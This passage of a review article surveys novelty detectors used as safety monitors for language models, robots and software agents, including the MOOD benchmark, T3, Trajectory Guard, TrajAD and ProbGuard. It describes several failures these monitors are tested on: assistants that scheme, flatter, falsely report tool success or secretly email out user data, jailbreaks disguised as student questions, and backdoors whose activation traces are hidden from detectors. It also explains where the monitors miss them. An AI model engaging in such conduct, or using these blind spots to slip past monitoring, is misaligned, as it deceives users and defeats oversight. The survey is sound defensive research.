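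*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) likewise feeds its detectors the codes of sparse autoencoders, along with the output of a normalising flow. *APT-LLM* (2025) does use reconstruction error, on embeddings that small language models produce from records of computer activity. But it is designed to detect intruders on a computer network, and it uses the language models only to represent the records.

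The closest thing to a direct test is ViM, a baseline in *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful prompts. The study used an embedding model, which turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. ViM in effect combines the PCA reconstruction error of this list with a classifier's outputs. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66 on six collections of toxic text, and between 0.14 and 0.40 on six collections of harmful requests. Many harmful requests therefore looked more normal than the safe prompts did. The team had to improvise the classifier, so the reconstruction error may not be the cause of the poor scores. A nonlinear autoencoder on the protected model's own activations could also behave differently.

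Attackers can also evade scores based on activations. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that detectors based on hidden activations can fail when attackers disguise the traces a backdoor leaves in those activations. The paper's own method, which estimates how far a model's response depends on trusted training data, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several types of language-model backdoor.

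### The MOOD benchmark

MOOD, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, is the most direct test of perplexity and Mahalanobis distance as safety monitors. It was designed to test whether a monitor can catch kinds of misbehaviour that its developers did not foresee. The team trained its own guard models, which are classifiers that recognise unsafe conversations, on the benchmark's restricted training set of 85,164 labelled conversations.

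The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic. A language model wrote the answers, with instructions to aim for a given level of harm, and a second model judged which conversations were safe. The team then tested its monitors on seven kinds of failure missing from this set:

| Failure | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A harmful request written in a simple cipher | 583 |
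| Missing or failed tools | A tool returns an error, and the assistant reports success | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails out the user's data | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes a web page that lets attackers tamper with its database | 1,998 |
| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning plans to lead the user into danger | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant praises a user's brilliance and endorses a careless repair | 2,203 |
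| Controlling | The assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour | 1,499 |

The first four failures have prompts unlike those in training, while the last three have ordinary prompts but unusual answers. To check that the failures were absent from the training data, the team had a language model search it for each one. The model usually found matches in less than 1% of conversations, and the team attributes most of these matches to the model's mistakes. The highest rate was 7.8%, for controlling answers in the guard model's training set.

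The perplexity detector was a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The Mahalanobis detector used the guard model's last-layer activations at the final token. Feng and colleagues added each novelty score to the guard model's score,

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda S_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

and chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce the number of familiar unsafe conversations caught. The threshold for every monitor was the value that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. With Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, recall was:

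| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
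| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, of which every monitor in the table caught about 91%. Without that set, the average detection rate over the seven sets of unseen failures rises from 31.3% for the guard model to 39.2% with both novelty scores. This gain is slightly larger than the one in the published averages, but the detection rates are lower, and most of the unseen failures still go undetected.

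The improvement on jailbreaks is large and compares well with using a bigger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both novelty scores averaged 36.7%, while a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone averaged 36.0%. With Gemma 2 27B, however, adding both scores raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%, and the team suspects that its training settings did not suit that model. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.5%, the gain for Gemma 2 9B shrank to about two percentage points, although the figures for the 1% rate in the same comparison do not quite match the main results.

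The result also depended on which activations the detector used. The team tried six versions of the Mahalanobis detector, using either the pretrained model or the guard model and three ways of reducing the tokens' activations to one list. The version that used the guard model's final token raised the average to 44.8%, while the other five reached between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the guard model alone. The best novelty score therefore relied on activations shaped by labelled examples of harm, although a novelty detector is supposed to work without such examples.

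### Why tool deception and insecure code escape

Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model learns to treat every tool call as safe because tool calls never fail in its training data. A novelty score therefore has to overcome the guard model's confident wrong answer. They plotted the guard model's activations and found that familiar conversations lie mostly along a single line, from safe to unsafe. Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative gains for failures that lie away from this line, including tool deception and insecure code, though those gains were from a baseline of almost zero.

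The team attributes the perplexity results to dilution. Flattery runs through most of a sycophantic answer, so many of its tokens are surprising. But in one tool conversation, where a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, very few tokens have high perplexity, and averaging over the whole exchange obscures them.

Dilution is probably only part of the explanation. A page of code looks nothing like the chats in the guard model's training set, so all of it should be unfamiliar to the model, yet adding perplexity caught only 0.1% of the insecure code. Code and tool calls follow rigid formats, and a pretrained model can predict much of them, so they may have low perplexity however unfamiliar they are, just as smooth images have high likelihood under a model trained on photographs. This would also explain why adding perplexity reduced recall on hidden tool calls from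 2.8% to 0.1%.

Instead of using a novelty score, developers can train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven failures to the training data and measuring recall on the one left out. The variety helped with scheming and hidden tool calls but not reliably elsewhere, and they concluded that developers should not depend on it alone. The resulting guard models had an average recall of 51.8% over the seven failures, against 39.2% for the original guard model with both novelty scores. Some of that advantage arises because the two kinds of tool deception resemble each other. Without those two sets, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%. Developers who know of many failures can use both approaches.

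### The Swahili test

The 1% false positive rate in MOOD applies only to safe conversations like those in training. To see what happens with safe but unfamiliar ones, the team had 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili:

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged | Published average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 44.8% |
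| With both | 97.8% | 45.7% |
| With Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili examples added | 7.6% | 44.8% |
| With a language model's stated uncertainty | 1.1% | 41.2% |

With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 492 of the 500 harmless conversations. Adding 20 examples cut this to 38 with no loss of recall, but that rate of 7.6% is still well above the 1% target. The fix suits languages, which are easy to recognise and collect examples of, but it works only for kinds of novelty that someone has already noticed. A new file format, a regional dialect or a sudden news event could set off a similar burst of alarms before anyone adds examples.

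In the last row of the table, a language model instead reads the conversation and outputs its confidence that the assistant behaved acceptably. Adding this measure raised recall by 2.4 points with hardly any alarms on Swahili. This looks like a better tradeoff than Mahalanobis distance, but with Qwen2.5 1.5B, the same addition lowered average recall from 29.3% to 28.3%.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

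If predictable text has low perplexity whether or not it is familiar, one remedy is to ask how much fine-tuning improved the prediction. Andi Zhang and colleagues proposed this in 2024, in a paper whose title calls a fine-tuned language model "already a powerful out-of-distribution detector". The score is the average log-likelihood ratio between the fine-tuned model and the base model it started from:

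$$R(x)=\frac{1}{T}\bigl[\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\log p_{\text{base}}(x)\bigr]$$

A low log-likelihood ratio between the fine-tuned model and the base model means a text is novel. Ren and colleagues used the same idea for images and DNA, and here the base model serves as the background model. In an invented example, a bank fine-tunes a model on its letters. On a typical letter, the base model's loss is 2.5 nats per token and the fine-tuned model's is 2.0, so the log ratio is 0.5 per token. On a page of computer code, the losses are 0.8 and 0.9, so the log ratio is −0.1. The ratio correctly ranks the code as more novel than the letter, whereas perplexity would rank it as less novel.

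Both models assign a rare surname a similarly low probability, so its effect largely cancels in the ratio. This should reduce the variation between ordinary conversations and make a small anomaly easier to see. But the ratio is still an average over tokens, so some dilution remains. The ratio also would not catch the fraudulent letter to the bank's customer, because the letter imitates the real ones.

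Ganguly and colleagues object that such ratios take too much compute and depend on the base model covering every anomaly. The second objection is stronger, because when both models predict an input badly, the ratio is as unreliable for text as it is for images. A base model trained on very little Swahili might have this problem with Swahili. The extra compute depends on what is already running. A perplexity detector like MOOD's already needs a fine-tuned copy, so the ratio requires only one more pass through a model of the same size. Feng and colleagues did not include the ratio in MOOD, though it would be a natural place to try it.

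### Much stronger results from Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues report far better detection than MOOD does. Their method, T3, learns only from safe prompts. It uses the idea of a typical set but measures a prompt's typicality by its neighbours instead of its likelihood. Three embedding models each turn a prompt into a list of numbers, and T3 computes four features from each list.

For two of its four features, T3 draws a ball around each prompt in a reference set of safe prompts, just large enough to contain that prompt's $k$ nearest neighbours in the set. "Precision" records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and "density" is based on how many it falls inside. For the other two features, T3 draws a ball around the new prompt that contains its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test. "Recall" is the share of safe reference prompts inside that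 ball, not the share of anomalies caught, and "coverage" records whether the ball contains any safe reference prompts. T3 then computes the novelty score with a simple statistical model fitted to these features on safe data.

For the main tests, the reference set contained about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions to assistants. The team describes its FPR95 figures as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But the figures fit the opposite definition. In one test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the reported value is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 and cannot be a share of 250. In another, 22.17% is 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, while no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts gives that percentage. The figures therefore appear to show the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. The results for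 one version of T3, read in that way, are:

| Harmful prompts | AUROC | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| PolyGuard (breaches of workplace policy) | 0.998 | 0.4% |
| Civil Comments (toxic online comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| OR-Bench (toxic requests) | 0.934 | 25.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
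| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

On this reading, the paper's headline claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives is about missed harmful prompts. T3 clearly beat the guard models on most collections of toxic text. But on four of the six collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, at least one trained classifier had a higher AUROC than both versions of T3. Checking a small language model's output every 20 tokens as it was generated increased generation time by at most 6%.

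### Why the two studies disagree

In most of T3's tests, the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant, such as requests to explain or summarise something, while the harmful ones come from tweets, comment sections, lists of attacks and other sources. The two sets therefore differ in source, format and topic as well as in harm. A detector that only distinguished tweets from instructions would separate OffensEval from the safe prompts very well. The reported tests do not measure how often T3 flags harmless tweets, which would show whether it relies on this difference.

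The tests in other languages have the same gap, because they give no separate false positive rate for harmless text in each language. T3 kept an AUROC near 0.98 on toxic text in 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues attribute to a geometric signature of harm that does not depend on language. In MOOD's Swahili test, Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the harmless text. T3's embedding models may handle languages better, but a high AUROC on harmful German or Japanese text does not show that they do.

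Tests in which both sets share a source are more informative, but their results conflict. On HH-RLHF, the team labeled the answers people preferred as safe and the answers they rejected as harmful. T3 and every other method had an AUROC of about 0.5. The team attributes this to profanity in the preferred answers and to pairs that are often nearly identical. People also reject answers for being unhelpful, so this test is harder than a fair one.

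The results on OR-Bench are better evidence for T3. The benchmark's safe prompts sound alarming enough that assistants often refuse them. The team trained T3 on 3,500 of these prompts, then tested it on other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones from the same benchmark. Its AUROC of 0.934 suggests that T3 can detect more than a change of source, at least when the reference set closely matches the safe prompts it receives in use. DuoGuard, a guard model trained on harmful examples, scored 0.931, so T3 matched a specialised classifier on this test without training on any harmful prompts.

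The team also tested a jailbreak method called HILL, which rewrites harmful requests as innocent-sounding questions from a student. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and missed two of the 46 prompts. This suggests that T3 can catch disguised requests, but it may have detected the prompts' style rather than their hidden purpose, because all 46 follow one recipe and the safe prompts came from a separate collection. Testing T3 on harmless questions written to the same recipe would show which it detected.

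T3 also has an advantage in its tests that it would lose in many deployments, because its recall and coverage features depend on the other prompts under test. When thousands of toxic tweets are tested together, each tweet's nearest neighbours are other tweets, so its ball is small and contains few safe prompts. A single attack among ordinary prompts has only ordinary neighbours. Its ball has to reach $k$ of the $n$ prompts under test, and if those resemble the reference set, it will also contain roughly $k/n$ of the safe reference prompts. Ganguly and colleagues derive the same share for a normal prompt, so this share would not distinguish the attack. When they removed both the recall and coverage features, the FPR95 rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%.

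MOOD is a harder test in other ways too. It allows a false alarm rate of 1% on familiar conversations, while T3's figures seem to allow 5%. In three of MOOD's seven failures, the prompt is ordinary and only the answer is wrong, whereas T3's main tests score only prompts. MOOD's safe and unsafe training conversations take their prompts from the same source, as do the scheming, sycophantic and controlling test sets, so a detector gains little there from recognising where a prompt came from.

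MOOD also contains clues in subject and format that can make a response look novel. In its published example of scheming, the answer opens with a labelled section of private reasoning, which would look novel whatever its content. The insecure code differs from the safe chats in both subject and format, yet the monitors missed nearly all of it.

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 works when engineers choose a reference set that is truly safe. MOOD's detectors had such a set, since a model had checked every conversation in it, but they still missed almost all the tool deception. They used simpler scores than T3, so the comparison is not exact. Running T3 on MOOD one conversation at a time, with harmless tweets, Swahili chats and successful tool calls among the safe examples, would show how much of T3's lead comes from the method rather than the test data.

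## Novelty detection on robots and software agents

Robots and software agents take a series of actions themselves, whereas an assistant that only writes text leaves any action to someone else. A tripwire on a robot or agent therefore has to evaluate a sequence of observations and actions.

Suppose the bank gives its assistant more tools. In one session it looks up a customer, changes the phone number on her account, resets her password and pays a new recipient. Staff do each of these things every day, but a fraudster could empty an account by doing them all within a few minutes. A detector that scores each step separately would raise no alarm. One that compares whole sessions with past ones would flag almost every long session as new, because 20 tools and ten steps allow about ten trillion possible sequences. A useful detector has to learn which steps tend to follow which, and for what tasks.

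An agent also creates many of its own inputs. A robot arm that copies human demonstrations may place its gripper slightly off target. The next camera image then differs slightly from those in the demonstrations, which makes the next movement a little worse, and the error grows. But an input can also be novel because the agent is making progress, as when it finishes one job and opens a file it has never needed before.

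### Reconstruction error as a tripwire for vehicles

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images on a camera-guided robot. The robot could navigate with a trained neural network or with a slower, safe behaviour that did not use the network. When the autoencoder reconstructed a camera image poorly, the robot switched to the safe behaviour. In familiar types of environment, it drove 50% faster than with the safe behaviour alone. In unfamiliar ones, it used the safe behaviour and collected images for further training.

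This design satisfies premise 5 almost automatically, because the robot always has something safe to do and a false alarm only slows it down. Few systems have a fallback with so little downside.

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to predict crashes from reconstruction error. Their tool, SelfOracle, monitored three neural networks that steered a simulated car. Its reference data were 124,638 images from laps of three tracks in normal conditions. Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard model for skewed positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors and used the curve to set the alarm threshold. In one example, the average error was about 0.038, and the curve put 1% of normal errors above about 0.065. SelfOracle averaged the error over several recent frames so that a single odd frame would not set off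 the alarm.

The test consisted of 72 simulations. Nine used the training conditions, and the others added darkness, rain, snow or fog that varied over a 60-second cycle. An alarm counted as a prediction only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car hit something or left the road. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, four of the networks that supplied the error performed as follows:

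| Network | AUROC | Failures predicted | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

The variational autoencoder predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%), but only 28% of its alarms in altered conditions came before a failure. Unfamiliar weather and dangerous driving overlapped, as premise 3 requires, but the car got safely through most of the unfamiliar stretches that raised an alarm. The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions alongside the 77%, while its results give 4.6%. A stricter threshold lowered the false alarm rate in normal conditions to 0.2%, but the autoencoder then predicted only 56% of failures.

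AUROC is a poor guide to how a detector performs in live use, as the LSTM's results show. The LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts each frame from earlier ones, had an AUROC almost as high as the variational autoencoder's, yet it predicted fewer than a tenth of the failures. It raised no false alarms in normal conditions, where the threshold should have allowed a rate of 5%, so the threshold set from the fitted curve was evidently far too high.

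Performance fell only slightly when the alarm had to come six seconds before a crash. Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be partly due to their tracks, where the injected conditions worsened smoothly and continuously. Heavy rain raises the reconstruction error well before the car reaches the bend where it crashes, so an alarm about the rain counts as a prediction of the crash. They left the car's response to an alarm for future work, so the experiment does not show whether six seconds is enough time to respond.

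### Policies that learn from successful demonstrations

Many current robots run on a learned policy, a network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. In imitation learning, the policy learns from recordings of people doing the task successfully. Failed runs are therefore outside the reference distribution almost by definition, which makes premise 3 more plausible for these robots than for a language model.

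Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a detector called FAIL-Detect on this basis. They acknowledge that a policy can also fail through bad luck. Modern policies sample their movements from a learned distribution, and a poor sample can ruin a run even when the camera image is ordinary. Presumably the novelty appears only after the part has slipped out of the gripper, so a tripwire could detect the failure but not predict it.

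Their preferred score comes from a normalising flow $f$ trained on observations $o_t$ from successful runs. A full log-likelihood needs the flow's volume term, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they drop that term and keep only the squared length of the latent vector:

$$s_t=\lVert f(o_t)\rVert^2$$

The flow should map familiar observations to vectors that resemble standard normal noise, and unfamiliar ones to longer vectors. Using vector length as the novelty score detected failures more accurately and sooner than earlier methods, both in simulation and on real robots. Nalisnick and colleagues had poor results with a similar latent distance on images. One likely reason is that this flow receives extracted image features and robot positions instead of pixels.

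The threshold changes during the task because normal scores may differ between reaching for a towel and folding it. At each time step, it is the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin. The score covers only the two most recent observations, so it could miss a run in which every moment looks normal but the steps happen in the wrong order.

Some unfamiliar runs still succeed. In one test, Xu and colleagues gave a towel-folding robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, neither of which was in its training data. The robot usually failed, but not always. An alarm that stopped every such run at the start would therefore prevent some successes.

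### Prediction error in place of reconstruction error

An autoencoder receives the image it has to rebuild. A world model has a harder job, which is to predict the next observation from the previous observations and the robot's actions. If $z_{t+1}$ is the code of the next observation and $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the model's prediction, the novelty score is the prediction error:

$$e_t=\lVert z_{t+1}-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

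Comparing a world model's predictions with what happens can catch familiar images in an unfamiliar order. If a robot pushes a block across a table that has become slippery, every frame may look normal, and an autoencoder will reconstruct each one well. But the block will travel further after each push than the world model predicts.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model only on normal runs, using codes from an existing video autoencoder, and compares two scores for detecting failures. The first is the prediction error, and the second is the model's uncertainty, measured as the average standard deviation of its predictions. The uncertainty score is available before the next observation arrives. The tests used a simulated block-pushing task and recordings of two-armed robots handling cables in data centres.

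Both scores outperformed five earlier methods, including an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the flow score from FAIL-Detect. The world model's failure detection rate was 3.8% higher than that of the next-best learned method, and the world model had about a twentieth as many trainable parameters.

In the simulated part of the test, Ward and colleagues made the robot fail by recolouring the block or by reducing or removing its friction, and counted those runs as failures. They included no runs with harmless changes, so a detector that flagged any change would have scored as well as one that detected failure. The cable recordings are better evidence because their annotated failures come from robots doing real maintenance work.

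Detectors of this kind often set their threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks a new score against scores from held-out normal runs. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and sets the threshold at their highest score. A twentieth successful run from the same distribution has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes, and Ward and colleagues list worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators among the causes.

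The reference model can change too, if engineers keep training it. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a monitor, Check-VLA, that avoids this by comparing the robot's planned movements against a separate world model with fixed parameters.

A world model trained only on successful demonstrations is biased towards predicting success. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) adapted a model to a new scene using only successful demonstrations, then gave it the actions from 71 failed attempts at a task with a cup. For 65 of them, the model predicted a future that resembled success. In one case, the robot lost its grip, but the model predicted that it would hold on.

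This optimism would hurt a monitor that checks the model's predictions before the robot acts. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes might even benefit, because a predicted grasp differs greatly from a dropped cup, but it would raise the alarm only after the drop. The paper's fix raised the AUROC for detecting failures from 0.67 to 0.90, but it used recorded failures for training.

### Harmless changes and subtle errors

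*RAFAIL* (2026) points out that these scores measure deviation, not failure. It instead tracks relationships that matter to the task, such as the one between a gripper and an object, and learns from successful demonstrations how much each one matters. On three real tasks, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and on successful runs) was 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing, so it still made many mistakes.

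*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second stage to the novelty detector. When the anomaly score crosses its threshold, a vision-language model examines the scene and discards alarms about harmless changes. This can reduce false alarms, but it cannot catch a failure that the first stage missed. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also works without examples of failure, and combines two detectors that catch different kinds of failure.

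Other teams train detectors on failures directly. *Foresight* (2026) feeds a world model's codes to a detector that learns from runs labelled as successes or failures. Labelling takes less work because nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. However, the world model may be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

The most informative test on new tasks comes from *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026). Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, so operators can give them tasks that nobody demonstrated. The paper's method uses labelled failures to train a small probe on such a model's internal activations, and sets limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms. On unseen tasks, those limits held in up to 86% of runs, against at most 21% for the other methods.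 How well a threshold works on one task may therefore be a very poor guide to its error rates on the next. The probe does better on new tasks, but it is trained to classify failures rather than to detect novelty.

### Three monitors for software agents

Monitors for software agents divide in a similar way. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) scores an agent's plan with a recurrent autoencoder. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model to find the first bad step in a record of an agent's work. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an agent will reach a state that an expert has defined as unsafe.

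| System | Material for training and tuning | Anomalies in the test | Test on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | Good plans, with synthetic anomalies to set the threshold | Synthetic, plus attacks and failures from two outside collections | Recall only |
| TrajAD | Good runs and synthetic bad runs in equal numbers | Synthetic | Yes, one new domain |
| ProbGuard | 30 runs per task or scenario, and a definition of "unsafe" | The agents' own violations, in simulation | No |

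Only Trajectory Guard is close to being a novelty detector.

### Trajectory Guard

Trajectory Guard turns the task description and every step of the plan into embeddings. A recurrent encoder reads the steps in order and compresses them into a code of 128 numbers, from which a decoder rebuilds the sequence. A second, smaller network turns the task description into a code of the same length. Write $v$ for the code of the task, $u$ for the code of its own plan and $u'$ for the code of a plan that belongs to another task. The loss is

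$$L=\max\bigl(0,\ d(v,u)-d(v,u')+1\bigr)+0.5\,L_{\text{rec}},$$

where $d$ is distance and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the mean squared reconstruction error of the steps. The first part pulls each task towards its own plan and pushes it away from other plans. If the task lies 0.4 from its own plan and 0.9 from another, this part is 0.5, and it reaches zero once the other plan is at least 1 further away. It penalises a sensible plan for the wrong task. The reconstruction part penalises a sequence of steps unlike those in ordinary plans.

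The training set held 5,752 good plans. Some were lists of plain-English commands from business settings such as banking and telecoms, and others were structured calls to software tools. To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three bad steps into good plans. In one example, a plan to change a family's phone contracts was given the steps "Search for new applications to download" and "Check for scheduled tower maintenance".

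Results on these synthetic anomalies appear below as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
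| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The test had 836 anomalies and 1,000 good plans, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.63. Two of the standard methods scored lower, and the variational autoencoder scored only slightly higher. Advani attributes these low scores to averaging. These baselines received one embedding per plan, the mean over all its steps, which dilutes a bad step just as averaging over tokens dilutes a bad sentence in a conversation. The mean also discards the order of the steps.

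Comparing the plan with the task probably explains more of the improvement than restoring the order does. On the validation plans, a version trained only on reconstruction, the part that resembles an ordinary novelty score, had an F1 of 0.75. A version trained only to match plans to tasks had 0.82, and the full model had 0.92.

Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics card, whereas the language-model judges took 557 to 735 milliseconds over the internet. This difference would matter for an agent that acts many times a second. For an agent that already waits several seconds for a language model to choose its next step, another half-second would probably be acceptable, and the best judge was slightly more accurate than Trajectory Guard. Two of the judges date from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

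In tests on outside data, Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failure logs from Who&When, a collection of mistakes by teams of agents. Neither test set included any good runs, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 100%. The runs also came from different sources than the training plans, so differences in format or subject may have triggered some of the alarms. The same problem made T3's results on tweets hard to interpret. The published precision and recall imply that about 5% of good plans of the familiar kind set off an alarm. The rate for good plans on unfamiliar tasks, which an agent's operator would most need to know, is unknown.

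F1 also fell with plan length, from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of 11 or more. A code of 128 numbers cannot hold a long plan in full, so valid long plans have larger reconstruction errors and raise more false alarms.

The bank's account takeover would be a hard case for this design. If the request mentions a lost phone and an urgent payment, the plan fits the task. Each step also follows naturally from the one before, so both parts of the score could be low.

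### TrajAD

Liu and colleagues start from records of successful agent runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks. They corrupt one step and have a language model continue the run from there, so the error's consequences look natural. Because they choose which step to corrupt, they know which one the detector should flag. Some of the resulting runs fail through a wrong action or faulty reasoning, others waste steps in loops or detours, and others carry on after the task has finished or become impossible.

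The wasted steps show how familiar actions can form a bad sequence. In one household task, the agent cleaned the same object twice. An untrained language model classified the run as normal because cleaning is a normal action and the task still succeeded, but TrajAD flagged it.

The full dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous. The detector is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On held-out runs it had an F1 of 81.8%, against 70.4% for the same model without fine-tuning. It also identified the first bad step in 53.8% of cases, while no model without fine-tuning reached 10%. Knowing the first bad step could let an agent return to the point just before the error instead of starting again, at least where the agent can undo its actions.

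To test transfer, the team left all the household tasks out of training. F1 on those tasks barely changed, at 83.1% compared with 83.8% when training included them, but accuracy in locating the error fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. Of the three systems, only this one had a proper test on unfamiliar work, including good runs, and it did well at detection. But the same procedure produced the anomalies in both training and test, so the system faced familiar kinds of mistake in a new domain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about failures that nobody thought to simulate.

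F1 peaked at 85.3% with 50,000 synthetic training runs and fell to 81.8% with the full set. A model twice the size did no better.

### ProbGuard

A household robot can endanger people through a series of actions that are each safe on their own. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a robot that turns on the stove to boil water, then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. The danger comes from how long it stays away. Their monitor, ProbGuard, therefore measures how close an agent is to a defined hazard, whether or not the situation is unusual.

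An expert first picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moves between states in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. In one model, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, in the kitchen", or about 17%. The probability $r_s$ of eventually reaching the hazard from state $s$ then follows from

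$$r_s=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,r_{s'},$$

with $r=1$ for the hazard itself and $r=0$ for a safe ending.

In an invented example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove on has a 20% chance of leaving and an 80% chance of finishing safely. Once outside, it has a 70% chance of coming back and a 30% chance of staying away too long. The probabilities of eventual failure from inside and outside the kitchen satisfy $r_{\text{in}}=0.2\,r_{\text{out}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}=0.3+0.7\,r_{\text{in}}$, which give about 0.07 and 0.35. The probability of staying safe is therefore 93% in the kitchen and 65% outside. An alarm that sounds when this probability falls below 90% would go off as soon as the robot leaves, before anything has gone wrong.

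Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Response | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In the top row, the agent behaved unsafely so often that an autoencoder trained on its ordinary runs would have learned to reconstruct the violations, so a novelty score would not have flagged them reliably. ProbGuard can still use such runs because an expert defines which states are unsafe, regardless of how common they are.

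They also monitored Apollo, a self-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. With the alarm set to sound when the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 30%, it caught all seven and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the collision or violation, and three of the seven came less than a second before. A threshold of 70% gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but it also flagged every safe drive, so the longer warning has no practical value.

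Each model was built from only 30 recorded runs, whereas the formal guarantee for driving would need between 185 and 1,016. A new kind of task needs new recordings and a new set of facts, and the team did not test any model on tasks other than those it was built for. ProbGuard also relies on an expert to think of the relevant facts in advance. If no one has listed a gas leak among them, a leak does not change the robot's state in the model or the estimated risk.

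## Thresholds, false alarms and the response to an alarm

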